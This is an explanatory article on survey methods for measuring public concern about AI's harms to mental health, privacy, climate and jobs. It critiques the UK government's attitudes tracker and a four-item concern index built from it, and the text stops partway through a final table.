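# Public concern about AI's effects on mental health, privacy, climate and jobs: how surveys measure it

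## How a worry about AI becomes a survey number

Governments, universities, think tanks and polling firms measure public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) by asking samples of people what harm they expect from AI and how much it troubles them, then publishing the answers as percentages. This research is recent and scattered. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of roughly 1,800 questions from 218 studies dated 2014 to 2023 and found that researchers mostly lacked an established way to measure the same attitude from one study to the next.

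Possible harms to mental health, privacy, the climate and jobs come up repeatedly. Stephany and Duszynski (2026) focused on these four in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, which studied why British women use generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) less often than men.

### The four harms in a questionnaire

An item is a single survey question, or one line in a list where people answer each line separately. An item on mental health usually refers to dependence on chatbots or to distress that people attribute to AI. Often the item reads only "mental health", and respondents decide for themselves what it covers. One may think of a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot, while another may think of an office worker who sleeps badly because of talk of redundancies, which is arguably a worry about jobs.

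Privacy items concern the misuse or leakage of personal data, such as a company reusing private messages or a thief stealing them. Climate items concern the electricity use, water use and carbon emissions of data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Some pollsters ask about data centres directly, but the answers can reflect worries other than climate. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that Americans worried mainly about heavy energy use and higher utility bills for local residents, and people can have both worries without being concerned about the climate.

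A survey question about AI and jobs can measure worry about the respondent's own job or about jobs in general. Bentley University and Gallup asked Americans whether AI would reduce the total number of US jobs over the next decade, and nearly eight in ten said it would, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Respondents can expect this and still feel secure in their own jobs. Worry about effects on the country or on people in general is called societal concern, to distinguish it from personal concern, which is worry about effects on oneself. The distinction applies to all four harms, though pollsters draw it most often for jobs.

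### Four things that go by the name of concern

Reports use "concern" for at least four different answers. A person may feel worried, expect a bad effect, rank one risk above others, or oppose some use of AI or the building of something AI needs. Expecting a bad effect is a forecast and need not come with any feeling.

Climate researchers faced this problem earlier. In *A framework for classifying climate change questions used in public opinion surveys*, Kenny, Geese and colleagues (2024) sorted the questions in more than 315 questionnaires, separating perceived threat, worry, importance relative to other issues, and support for policies. They note that worry and the expectation of bad consequences go together, but that people can expect bad consequences without worrying. Bouman (2020) describes worry as more experiential than concern and less calculated than perceived risk.

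An invented respondent, Helen, shows how much the four can differ. She is 52 and does the payroll for a building firm. Four pollsters call her in the same week to ask about AI and the climate.

| What the pollster asks | Helen's answer | Does she count as concerned? |
|---|---|---|
| How worried are you about AI's effect on the climate? | Not very worried | No |
| Over the next ten years, will AI's effect on the environment be positive or negative? | Somewhat negative | Yes |
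| Which three of these ten risks of AI are the greatest? | Jobs, privacy, false information | No |
| Would you support or oppose a new data centre in your area? | Strongly oppose | Yes |

Helen's answers are consistent. She thinks AI uses a great deal of electricity, has more pressing things on her mind, and does not want lorries on her road. Her answers on privacy might show the opposite pattern. She might worry about a medical letter she once pasted into a chatbot and put privacy at the top of the list, yet expect new laws to improve matters and be glad that her doctor uses AI to take notes.

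Questions about feelings are rare in this field. Dreksler and colleagues classified 88% of the questions from the public opinion studies in their database as cognitive, meaning that they dealt with what people know, believe or judge. Only 4% dealt with emotions and 7% with behaviour. A headline about "worried" citizens may therefore be based on a question about beliefs or judgements, so the questionnaire is worth checking.

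### Who answers

Researchers recruit a probability sample at random from the population, for example from a list of addresses, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, often through an advertisement and usually for a reward. Of the 112 AI studies for which Dreksler and colleagues give sampling methods, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with some adjustment to make them resemble the population, and 43% used online samples with no adjustment.

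In 2021, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in samples and three samples from probability-based panels, 29,937 adults in all. It found that the opt-in samples were about half as accurate as the probability-based panels.

Some people in online opt-in polls will answer anything to collect the reward. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a test with 11,114 opt-in respondents. The questionnaire included four trap questions, including one about a social network that does not exist and one about visiting the International Space Station. Ten per cent said they had been to the space station, and 18% fell for at least one trap. Before any screening, 7% of the sample said yes to at least ten of fifteen ordinary yes/no questions. In an earlier Pew study, the equivalent share was 8% among opt-in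 respondents and 1 to 2% in probability samples. If a survey asks "Are you concerned about this?", people who habitually say yes will probably push every figure up. They also distort comparisons by age, because many of them claim to be under 30.

### What answers they can give

A rating question asks people to judge each risk separately on a scale. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), for example, participants rated twelve named AI risks from 1 ("Not concerned at all") to 5 ("Very concerned"). Survey researchers call a set of items like this, with the same question stem and answer options, a battery. A pick-list question asks people to choose from a list of risks, sometimes up to a maximum number. An open question lets people answer in their own words, and researchers then sort the answers into categories.

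Numbers from these formats are not interchangeable. Someone who is very concerned about all twelve risks on a rating question must leave nine unmarked on a pick-list that allows three choices, so an unmarked risk may still be one that the person takes seriously. Kenny and colleagues cite an example of this gap from New Zealand, where about two-thirds of respondents said that individuals bear responsibility for acting on climate change, but fewer than 20% named individuals as the *most* responsible. Open questions can miss a risk that a respondent cares about but doesn't think of during the interview. Pew Research Center warns that even within one format, the number, description and order of the options can influence the answers.

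Whether a question offers a middle option matters just as much. In a British survey by the Office for National Statistics, 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits and 14% thought the reverse, but the largest group, 43%, chose the middle option, "equal".

A survey result also depends on how pollsters treat people who don't know. Only 11% of the questions in Dreksler and colleagues' database offered a "don't know" answer; on the rest, respondents had to pick a side or skip the question. Pollsters who do offer it have to decide whether to include those responses in the total when they calculate percentages. Suppose that 480 of 1,000 people expect AI to damage mental health, 380 expect no damage and 140 don't know. The published figure is 48% if the total includes everyone, but 56%, a majority, if it excludes the 140. Both are arithmetically correct. The choice of base also matters when a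 pollster reports worry about losing one's job, which can be measured among workers only or among all adults, including the retired.

### Weighting

No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the responses, counting each person from an underrepresented group as more than one person and each person from an overrepresented group as less than one. Su, Boote and Olzinski (2024), in *Institutions of Democracy National Panel*, report a typical example from a US panel, a group of people who can be surveyed repeatedly. College graduates made up 51.8% of those who answered but 35.9% of adult citizens. Weighting by education alone would count each graduate as 35.9/51.8, or about 0.69 of a person, and each non-graduate as about 1.33. The researchers also adjusted for age, sex, race, region, past vote and several other characteristics at once, then trimmed the most extreme weights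 so that nobody counted for too much. After weighting, graduates made up 37.7% of the sample.

Suppose 40% of graduates and 60% of other people were worried about AI. The raw sample would give 49.6% worried and the weighted one 52.5%. Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollsters have measured. People who agree to take online surveys are plausibly more at ease with technology than other people of the same age and schooling. If so, the weights will probably leave much of that error in place.

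### The margin of error

A random sample differs from the population by chance, and the margin of error says by how much it plausibly does. At the usual 95% confidence level, about 95 of every 100 samples drawn in the same way would give a figure within the margin of the true one. For a percentage *p* and a sample of *n* people the margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and pollsters normally set *p* at 0.5, where the result is largest.

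Weighting makes the margin bigger, because a sample in which some people count double and others half carries less information than its size suggests. The design effect expresses the loss. Su and colleagues compute it from the weights *w*:

$$\text{design effect} = \frac{n\sum w^2}{\left(\sum w\right)^2}$$

The design effect from weighting equals 1 if everyone has the same weight. For four people with weights of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, it is 4 × 5.5 / 16, or about 1.4, where 5.5 is the sum of the squared weights and 16 is the square of the sum of the weights. The four interviews therefore give about as much precision as three equally weighted ones.

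The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for its sample of 1,320 US adults, estimated by a more elaborate method. Without the design effect, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.25/1,320), or 2.7 percentage points. Multiplying by the square root of 1.67, about 1.29, raises it to 3.5 points. The 1,320 interviews are therefore as precise as 790 from a simple random sample. According to Langer Research, an American polling firm, many published polls omit this adjustment and so understate their margins.

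Smaller groups have wider margins of error. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, gives a margin of 6.9 points for 200 people, even before weighting. Comparisons also have wider margins. A tracking survey repeats the same questions at intervals, and if different people answer each time (a repeated cross-section), chance affects both figures. If each wave has a margin of 3.5 points, the margin on the change is 3.5 × √2, or nearly 5 points, so a rise in worry from 40% to 44% could be due to chance. The margin on the change is usually smaller when the same people answer both times (a panel).

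Opt-in samples have no margin of error in this sense. Some pollsters publish a "credibility interval" for them, which looks the same in print but depends on assumptions that AAPOR calls difficult to validate. No margin covers errors that come from the question itself, so Helen's four pollsters would still have measured four different things even if each had interviewed a million people.

### Several items, one score

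A concern index is one score that researchers compute from several concern items, usually by averaging them. They average because chance factors, such as a misread word or a bad morning, can affect a single answer a good deal but partly cancel out over several. About 35% of the questions in Dreksler and colleagues' database belonged to such composites.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) includes a small index of this type. Its 1,800 US respondents rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements were that AI will probably cause widespread unemployment, that people risk losing control over their lives as AI takes over decisions, that military AI can escalate conflicts, and that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence. The average rating was 5.15.

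Reliability is how consistent a measure is, across its items or over repeated use. Researchers usually report consistency across items as Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that normally runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of items and the correlations between them. The four-item political outreach index has an alpha of 0.82, which most researchers would accept. It corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.53 between items. To measure consistency over time, researchers ask the same people the same question again and check how closely the two sets of answers agree.

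A high alpha does not establish validity, which is how far a measure captures what its makers say it captures. In the political outreach index, agreement means more perceived risk on all four statements. A respondent who agrees with everything therefore scores high on each, and a sample with many such people would have a high alpha for reasons that have little to do with AI. According to *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), most studies of risk perception also record a general sense that AI is risky without identifying what that sense consists of. The four items may correlate well because each picks up this general unease, and the index would then measure the unease decently but not the four particular harms.

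Averaging also discards information. On a five-point scale, someone who answers 5 on privacy and jobs and 1 on climate and mental health has the same average as someone who answers 3 throughout. Kenny and colleagues caution against merging different kinds of climate question for a similar reason. In Europe, people are more politically divided over how much they worry about climate change than over whether humans cause it, and an index that combined the two would blur that difference.

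## The UK government's tracker: choosing AI's greatest risks from a list

Stephany and Duszynski took their figures on the four harms from the Public Attitudes to Data and AI tracker, a UK government survey with four waves between late 2021 and summer 2024. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which led the government's work on trustworthy uses of data and AI, commissioned the first three waves. It commissioned the fourth after becoming the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In the unit's *Monitoring how public attitudes towards data and AI vary over time* (2022), officials promised to repeat the survey at consistent intervals, but the gaps ranged from about six months to just over a year.

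AI was a fairly minor topic in the tracker's first wave. The wave 1 report, CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022), has six main sections, only one of which is about attitudes to AI; another is about Covid-19. CDEI added new questions on AI for wave 3 in August 2023, when a third of respondents were using chatbots at least monthly. The wave 3 report, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, gives results for a question about AI's risks to society but no earlier figures for comparison.

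### The two samples

The main survey ran online among adults aged 18 and over. A much smaller telephone survey covered people who use little digital technology. Different people answered each time, so the tracker is a repeated cross-section.

| Wave | Online fieldwork | Online interviews | Telephone interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 November to 20 December 2021 | 4,250 | 200 |
| 2 | 27 June to 18 July 2022 | 4,320 | 200 |
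| 3 | 11 to 23 August 2023 | 4,225 | 209 |
| 4 | 15 July to 16 August 2024 | 4,947 | 200 |

For waves 3 and 4, the polling firm Savanta obtained its online respondents through Cint, a marketplace for survey panels. It set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region and socio-economic grade, then weighted the answers on the same traits. The official reports call the result "demographically representative", which is true for those five traits. But it is still an opt-in sample, with the weaknesses that Pew Research Center found in other opt-in samples.

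For UK-wide figures, wave 4's sample is effectively only slightly larger than wave 3's. Savanta interviewed extra people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to get usable results for each nation. Northern Ireland has only about 3% of UK adults but supplied 530 of the 4,947 online interviews, so the weights reduce those 530 to the equivalent of 137. The regional weights alone imply a design effect of about 1.14, which means the 4,947 interviews give about as much precision for the UK as 4,350 equally weighted ones.

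The tracker includes telephone interviews because an online survey misses people who rarely or never go online. To qualify, a person had to agree with three of five statements, such as not tending to use email or finding smartphones difficult. The telephone results are hard to compare with the online ones. In wave 4, 70% of the telephone group identified harm to the environment as a risk of data use, compared with 12% of the online sample. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) presents this as one of several very large differences between the two populations.

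Most of that difference probably comes from the format. Online respondents could name only their three greatest risks. The telephone group's percentages for six risks add up to 523, an average of more than five risks per person, so the same limit cannot have applied to them. The unit warns in its methods section that people may answer differently when they hear a question than when they read it on a screen, but it does not warn about the effect of the limit. The telephone figures are also imprecise, since some are based on fewer than 100 people.

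### The question about AI's risks

The risk question is Q39 in the questionnaire. It begins "Some people have suggested that there may be risks to society" from using AI. Respondents then read "Which of the following, if any, do you think represent the greatest risks from ..." and the instruction "Please choose up to three."

This pick-list question about societal concern does not measure how worried respondents are. Someone who thinks all the risks are grave can tick the same three boxes as someone who thinks they are all fairly small. The words "if any" let respondents reject the whole list, although they have just read in the opening sentence that other people see risks.

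CDEI stated the limit of three in its report on wave 3, and there is good evidence that it still applied in wave 4. CDEI marks reworded questions with a "b", and its list of changes for wave 4 shows Q39 without one and mentions only new answer options. The counts that Stephany and Duszynski published for wave 4 are also consistent with the limit. The 4,927 men and women in the sample chose the eleven risks 11,854 times in all, an average of 2.4 choices each, which is plausible if most people used all three choices and some used fewer.

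Four of the eleven risks correspond to jobs, mental health, privacy and the climate:

- AI will take people's jobs.
- AI will harm people's mental health and wellbeing.
- AI will collect and use personal data without consent.
- The energy demands of using AI will harm the environment.

The other seven are a loss of human creativity and problem-solving skills, humans losing control of AI, disinformation, cyber-crime and terrorism, decisions that humans cannot understand or explain, biased and unfair outcomes, and a lack of accountability.

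The four options differ in breadth. The mental health option is broad, since "wellbeing" could cover almost any unhappiness that people attribute to AI. The privacy option is narrow. It concerns companies or others taking data without permission, and someone who mainly fears a hacker stealing medical records might not choose it. The climate option specifies energy as the cause, so a respondent who objects to data centres' water use has no obvious option to choose.

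The list included the jobs and mental health options in both wave 3 and wave 4, but the privacy and energy options were new in wave 4. The tracker therefore cannot be used to compute an index of all four harms for any year before 2024.

### What people chose

CDEI's report supplies the percentages for wave 3. Those for wave 4 come from Stephany and Duszynski's counts.

| Risk | Wave 3 (2023) | Wave 4 (2024) |
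|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45% | 38% |
| Loss of creativity and problem-solving | 35% | 30% |
| Loss of control over AI | 34% | 28% |
| Personal data used without consent | Not on the list | 24% |
| Cyber-crime and terrorism | 23% | 20% |
| Decisions humans cannot understand or explain | 23% | 18% |
| Bias and unfair outcomes | 14% | 14% |
| Mental health and wellbeing | 16% of ages 18–34, 10% of ages 55+ | 10% |
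| Energy demands harming the environment | Not on the list | 9% |

In wave 4, 28% also chose disinformation and 21% chose a lack of accountability.

The wave 4 counts appear to be unweighted, because the age groups in the same table match the tracker's raw sample exactly. The table has 1,382 people aged 18 to 34, while the weighted figure would be 1,364. The raw sample contains too many people from Northern Ireland and Wales, but this should not change the figures much. Northern Ireland makes up 11% of the raw sample and 3% of the weighted one. Even if people there were ten percentage points more likely than others to choose a given risk, the UK figure would change by less than one point.

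Jobs were the most common choice in both waves. Respondents chose an average of 2.4 risks from a list of eleven, so the average share per risk was about 22%. Privacy was slightly above that in its first year on the list, while mental health and the climate were each below half of it. Some of the 90% who did not choose mental health may still see it as a risk, but rank losing work or losing control of AI above it.

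In wave 3, non-graduates picked jobs more often than graduates (48% to 41%), and younger adults were more likely than older ones to pick mental health. By contrast, on the separate question about the risks of *data use*, the oldest group generally worried most. The exception was harm to the environment, which 16% of people aged 18 to 34 chose in wave 4, compared with 7% of those aged 55 and over.

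### Did worry about jobs fall?

The share choosing jobs fell by seven points in a year. The change in the list is a likelier explanation than Britons becoming less worried about automation.

When each person can choose three risks, those who choose a new option mostly do so in place of an old one. Suppose that Helen, the payroll clerk whose three greatest risks were jobs, privacy and false information, had taken part in both waves. Privacy was not an option in 2023, so she might have picked loss of control as her third risk. In 2024 she would have switched to privacy. The figure for loss of control would have fallen even though her view of that risk had not changed.

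The totals are consistent with this. For every 100 respondents, people chose the six risks with figures for both waves 174 times in wave 3 and about 148 times in wave 4, a fall of 26. They chose the two new options 33 times. People chose five of the six old options less often in wave 4, which would be odd if they had really become less worried about jobs in particular.

Other parts of the survey also show little sign that the public has become calmer. Respondents in each wave were asked for the one word that best described how they felt about AI. "Scary" made up 9% of valid answers in wave 2 (292 of 3,132), 12% in wave 3 and 14% in wave 4. This is one of the tracker's few measures of feeling, but it is a rough one because a person who finds AI scary may also find it useful. "Scary" was a frequent answer even among wave 3 respondents who expected AI to be good for society.

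Wave 3 also suggests that people were already concerned about privacy before it appeared on the list. CDEI showed respondents pairs of imaginary uses of AI, with different purposes, benefits and risks, and asked which they preferred. Of the risks it tested, the theft of personal information put people off most.

### Rating AI's effects as positive or negative

A second question in the tracker, Q25b, asks people to rate how positive or negative AI's impact will be in various areas. Adding a new area to a rating question does not take answers away from the old ones, so Q25b gives a better idea than the pick-list of how views on jobs have changed over time. The share expecting a negative effect on job opportunities fell three points, from 43% in wave 3 to 40% in wave 4, compared with a seven-point fall on the pick-list.

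However, Q25b is about job opportunities "for people like you and your family", which is close to personal concern, while Q39 is about risks to society. The similar figures in wave 3, 43% and 45%, are partly a coincidence and may not have come from the same people.

In wave 4, 54% of the online sample expected AI to have a positive effect on "monitoring climate change", and 14% expected a negative one. This was the most favourable result for any area, ahead of healthcare at 52%. But the full option included examples such as analysing carbon emissions and watching for deforestation, so people were judging a use of AI that sounds obviously helpful. Someone could approve of that use and still worry about the electricity that data centres consume.

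The unit cites the 54% and the low share of people who chose environmental harm as a risk of data use, and infers that the public is not very aware of AI's environmental impact. Neither question measured awareness. A respondent may know about AI's energy use but rank three other risks higher. The unit would have had to ask people what they know about the impact, as it did about the data used to train AI, where 71% said they knew little or nothing.

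Q25b is less useful for measuring concern about mental health and privacy. It has an item on healthcare, but someone who expects AI to help doctors find tumours may still worry about chatbots and loneliness. The results the unit discusses do not include a rating for privacy.

### The same answer under a different name

Another question asks respondents to rate AI's overall impact on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). CDEI reported that 14% expected a positive impact in wave 3, and the unit reported 43% in wave 4, an apparent tripling in one year.

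Much of the increase comes from a new definition.

| Label | Scores in wave 3 | Result | Scores in wave 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8 to 10 | 14% | 6 to 10 | 43% |
| Neutral | 4 to 7 | 58% | 5 | 20% |
| Negative | 0 to 3 | 25% | 0 to 4 | 33% |

A person who answered 6 both times would count as neutral in 2023 and positive in 2024. A person who answered 4 would go from neutral to negative, which is why the negative share also rose. The unit explains the new cut-offs in a footnote and calls the adjustment slight, but readers who see only the headline figures won't know about it. This break is easy to repair, unlike a change in the answer list, because anyone with the individual scores can apply one definition to both years. CDEI published the raw data for wave 3, and the unit offers the wave 4 data on request.

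### After wave 4

In its wave 4 report, published in December 2024, the unit described the tracker as annual and said it planned to rotate questions in and out of future waves. But no later wave appears to have been published.

DSIT has since started a different survey, the Public Engagement Survey, which covers how people engage with science and technology in their daily lives. The survey, run by the research firm Verian, selects participants at random from the Post Office's list of UK addresses, and everyone aged 16 or over in a selected household can take part, online or on paper (DSIT, 2025). This makes it a probability sample, and in this respect clearly better than the tracker. DSIT's statement that random selection "ensures" that results reflect the whole population is too strong, because many people ignore survey invitations, and those who reply may differ from those who don't.

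The first results, from DSIT (2026), suggest that the tracker's online interviews could miss some older people. About 95% of UK adults had used the internet in the previous three months, compared with 78% of those aged 75 to 84 and 46% of those aged 85 and over. Even fewer of the oldest group, 13%, felt able to complete most digital tasks without difficulty.

The new survey cannot directly continue the old series because it recruits people differently, starts at 16 instead of 18, and offers paper forms instead of telephone interviews. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) faced the same problem when its public attitudes tracker moved from face-to-face interviews to an online panel and then, in autumn 2021, to a random sample of addresses. DESNZ tells readers not to compare the new figures directly with the old ones. Any difference may come partly from the kind of people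 each method reaches and partly from whether they answer on a screen, on paper or in front of an interviewer.

Even with identical wording, the change of method could affect the results. If DSIT put Q39 into the new survey and 44% chose jobs, the six-point rise since 2024 could come from a change in opinion, the new method, or both. The usual way to separate these effects is to run the old and new surveys together for one wave. If the old method gave 42% in the same month, about two of the six points would come from the method and about four from a change in opinion, give or take the sampling error in each figure.

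## A four-item concern index built from the UK tracker

In the tracker's 2024 wave, 20.4% of British men and 14.7% of British women used generative AI at least once a week for personal purposes. The gap was smaller for use at work, at 15.2% against 13.0%. Much of the research on digital inequality attributes such gaps to access, skill or confidence. Stephany and Duszynski suspected that people's views of AI's effects on society also mattered. To test this, they built a measure of concern from four of the eleven options in Q39, the tracker's question about AI's greatest risks.

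The study covers the 9,172 online respondents in the 2023 and 2024 waves. Weekly personal use rose from 14.3% to 20.4% among men and from 9.7% to 14.7% among women. The gap grew from 4.6 to 5.7 percentage points, even though women's use rose from 68% to 72% of men's. The index exists only for 2024, because the survey added two of its four options to the list that year, and it covers the 4,927 respondents who identified as women or men.

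### Scoring three people

Each of the four options counts as 1 if the respondent chose it and 0 if not. The index is the average of the four, where *M* stands for mental health, *C* for climate, *P* for privacy and *J* for jobs:

$$\text{index} = \frac{M + C + P + J}{4}$$

Helen, the payroll clerk, chose jobs, privacy and false information. Marcus and Priya are also invented respondents. Marcus is a retired firefighter who loses sleep worrying that AI will escape human control. He chooses loss of control, disinformation, and cyber-crime and terrorism. Priya is a trainee teacher who uses a chatbot most days and thinks society will manage AI's risks well enough. When asked for the greatest risks, she chooses mental health, personal data and energy use, which are the ones her pupils talk about.

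| | Mental health | Climate | Privacy | Jobs | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Marcus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Priya | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Priya scores as the most concerned of the three and Marcus as not concerned at all. Someone who rejected the whole list because they think AI poses no risks would get the same score as Marcus.

### Where the average of 0.20 comes from

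Stephany and Duszynski report a mean of about 0.20. The counts in their appendix are enough to rebuild it.

| Option | People who chose it | Share of the 4,927 | Share of all index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1,864 | 37.8% | 46.8% |
| Privacy | 1,205 | 24.5% | 30.2% |
| Mental health | 490 | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Climate | 426 | 8.6% | 10.7% |

The four counts add up to 3,985. If every respondent had chosen all four options, the total would have been 4 × 4,927, or 19,708. Dividing 3,985 by 19,708 gives 0.202.

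Jobs account for nearly half of the points because far more people chose them, even though the formula gives each item the same weight. If the number of people choosing mental health doubled, the mean would rise from 0.20 to 0.23. It would rise by almost the same amount if the number choosing jobs increased by a quarter. Changes in the index over time would therefore mostly reflect changes in how many people chose jobs and privacy.

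Between 19% and 62% of respondents could have scored 0, because the counts do not show how often the same people chose several of the four items. If the choices were independent, 39% would have scored 0.

### Predicting who uses AI

Stephany and Duszynski used the index in a random forest to predict which respondents were frequent users, meaning they used AI at least weekly. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which splits people by a series of yes/no questions. A tree might first separate those who can explain AI in detail from those who can't, then split each group by education, and so on until the people in each final group use AI about equally often. Because a single tree tends to pick up quirks of its sample, the method builds each tree from a random draw of respondents, with a random choice of predictors at each split, and averages the trees' predictions.

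The researchers trained six forests on the 2024 data, one for each sex in three age bands: 18 to 35, 36 to 50, and 51 and over. The predictors were self-rated digital literacy, education, occupation and the concern index. Splitting by age was sensible because 31% of people aged 25 to 34 were frequent users in 2024, compared with 5% of those aged 75 and over. In a model that ignored age, a difference between generations could easily look like an effect of concern.

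They judged the forests by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen frequent user a higher predicted chance of being a frequent user than it gives a randomly chosen other person. For example, a model might give two frequent users chances of 50% and 20%, and two other people chances of 30% and 10%. Of the four possible pairs of a frequent user and another person, the model puts three in the right order and one in the wrong order (20% against 30%), so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

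Using all four predictors, the six forests had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.70. This means they put 61 to 70 of every 100 pairs in the right order, which is modestly better than guessing. In an earlier version of the study, Stephany and Duszynski also printed a figure labelled "CV" beside each AUC. These figures ranged from 0.58 to 0.65 and presumably come from cross-validation, which tests a model on people left out of its training.

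Feature importance measures how much a forest's predictions depend on each predictor, as a share of the total for all predictors. The index accounted for 9 to 20% of that total. Among women, it ranked second in the youngest age band and first in the two older ones. Among men, it ranked fifth in the youngest band, first in the middle one and second in the oldest.

These are shares of the model's feature importance, not of the variation in adoption. In the abstract of the earlier version, the index "explains 9-18% of variation in adoption", a much stronger claim that is not in the current version. A model with an AUC of 0.65 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and 20% of its feature importance is a fifth of the small part it does explain.

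The rankings also favour the index. The forests treat each level of literacy, education and occupation as a separate predictor, which is how the index could rank fifth when there are only four variables. The chart in the earlier version has ten entries, including one each for low, medium and high digital literacy. The average share is therefore 10%, and the index's share ranges from slightly below that to about twice that. Literacy's importance is split across three entries, and their combined share could well exceed the index's in groups where the index ranks first.

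Feature importance also does not show the direction of a relationship. A predictor scores highly if it helps separate users from non-users, whether people with high values on it use AI more or less.

### The matched comparison

The forests describe a single year. The index can't be computed for 2023, so Stephany and Duszynski instead used optimism about AI's impact on society to study differences between the two waves. This measure presumably comes from the tracker's 0-to-10 rating of that impact.

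The tracker surveyed different people each time, so it can't show whether individuals changed their minds. Stephany and Duszynski paired each 2023 respondent with a 2024 respondent of the same sex and similar age, education and occupation. They split the pairs by whether the 2024 respondent was more optimistic than the 2023 one, then calculated how often the 2024 respondent used AI more in each group. They repeated the matching 100 times and averaged the results.

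Among women aged 18 to 35, the 2024 partner used AI more in 34% of the pairs with higher optimism, compared with 14% of the pairs without it. For young men the figures were 38% and 22%. When the researchers made the same comparison for digital literacy, the figures were 31% and 18% for young women and 46% and 19% for young men. They conclude that training alone could widen the gap between the sexes, whereas greater optimism goes with a narrower gap.

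The result for literacy is fairly striking, but the one for optimism is weaker than it looks. The difference was statistically significant for young women (20 points) but not for young men (16 points). Showing that optimism matters more to women would require testing the four-point gap between those differences. The confidence intervals describe how much the results varied over the 100 rounds of matching. Unless each round also drew a new sample of respondents, the intervals leave out much of the sampling error.

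Another problem is that the comparison would produce a result like this even if no adult in Britain had changed their views or habits between the two summers. Optimists use AI more than other people in any year, so in pairs where the 2024 partner happened to be more optimistic, that partner would usually be the heavier user too. The matched comparison is therefore another way of showing that optimism and use go together, and using AI may be what makes people optimistic. In the earlier version, the researchers wrote that increased optimism "raises" use among young women. They now warn against reading the result as cause and effect.

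The optimism data may also contain an error. In the appendix, the rows for people optimistic about AI's impact on society and on themselves are identical, with 1,944 people in each and the same rates of use to two decimal places. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit found that 43% of adults were positive about the impact on society and 39% about the impact on themselves. Since 1,944 is 39.5% of the sample, the figures for society are probably a copy of the personal ones. If the same error affected the matching, it compared 2023 views of AI's impact on society with 2024 views of its personal impact.

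In any case, optimism is not the index turned upside down. Priya expects AI to do more good than harm and still scores 0.75.

### What the limit of three does to the score

CDEI told respondents in 2023 to choose up to three risks, and the limit very probably still applied in 2024. If so, nobody could choose all four items, and the highest possible score is 0.75 rather than 1. However, in the earlier version, Stephany and Duszynski gave the index a maximum of 1. They may have been stating the range of the formula, but if a respondent actually scored 1, there was no three-risk limit. A researcher with the raw data could check whether anyone chose four risks.

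The limit on choices matters more for its effect on everyone else's scores than for ruling out the top score. About two-thirds of all choices, 7,869 of 11,854, went to the seven risks that the index leaves out. Someone alarmed by all eleven risks has to drop at least eight, and their score depends on which ones. Marcus would also have ticked jobs and privacy if he could, which would have given him the same score as Helen.

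The limit also lowers the correlations between the four items, because choosing one leaves fewer choices for the others. Suppose people choose three of the eleven risks at random. Each risk then has a 27% chance of being chosen (3 in 11). But someone who has chosen jobs has two choices left for the other ten risks, so their chance of also choosing mental health is only 20%. Across the sample, the correlation between any two items would be −0.1 from the limit alone. Real respondents don't choose at random, and some may pick related risks together, but the limit still pulls all the correlations down.

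The three-choice limit also largely fixes the mean. On average, 22% of respondents chose each option, so random choices would have given a mean index of 0.22, slightly above the actual 0.20. A low mean therefore doesn't show that Britons are only mildly concerned about AI, because a very worried population could produce the same figure as a relaxed one if people in both used most of their three choices.

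### Formative and reflective indices

Whether competing items ruin an index depends partly on the type of index. In a reflective index, the answers all reflect one underlying attitude. For example, a person with a strong general unease about AI should agree both that it threatens jobs and that it threatens control over one's life. The items should therefore correlate, and researchers can drop one without changing what they measure. The four agreement statements in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* form an index of this type.

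In a formative index, the items together define the concept being measured. A measure of social position, for example, might combine income, education and occupation. These needn't rise and fall together, and they aren't assumed to share a cause. A surgeon's income and medical degree are not both effects of an underlying social position. Dropping an item changes the definition, so researchers need to justify their choice of items and weights. Cronbach's alpha is of little use here because the items don't have to be consistent with one another.

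Stephany and Duszynski describe their index in reflective terms, as a measure of "broader concern about the societal consequences of AI", a general attitude that lies behind the four choices. But they built it formatively, by counting how many of four distinct harms each person chose. A reflective interpretation requires positive correlations between the items, and the limit pushes those correlations down. In the random example above, Cronbach's alpha would be about −0.6, which makes no sense for a scale meant to measure one attitude.

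It is more defensible as a formative index that counts how many of four particular harms a person places among AI's greatest risks. But the argument then depends on which harms are counted, and their account of how they built the index gives no reason for picking these four out of eleven. The index includes mental health but leaves out loss of control, which nearly three times as many people chose. Replacing climate and mental health with disinformation and loss of control would, in theory, give an equally good measure of societal concern, but it would sort respondents differently.

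The researchers also want the index to capture societal rather than personal concern. The question is worded in terms of risks to society, which supports them, but the wording doesn't show what people had in mind when they answered. For example, a call-centre worker who ticks "AI will take people's jobs" may well be thinking of her own job.

### Do people with higher scores use AI less?

If the index measures concern that keeps people from using AI, people who choose its four risks should use AI less than average. The appendix gives the share of frequent personal users in each group.

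| Respondents | All | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
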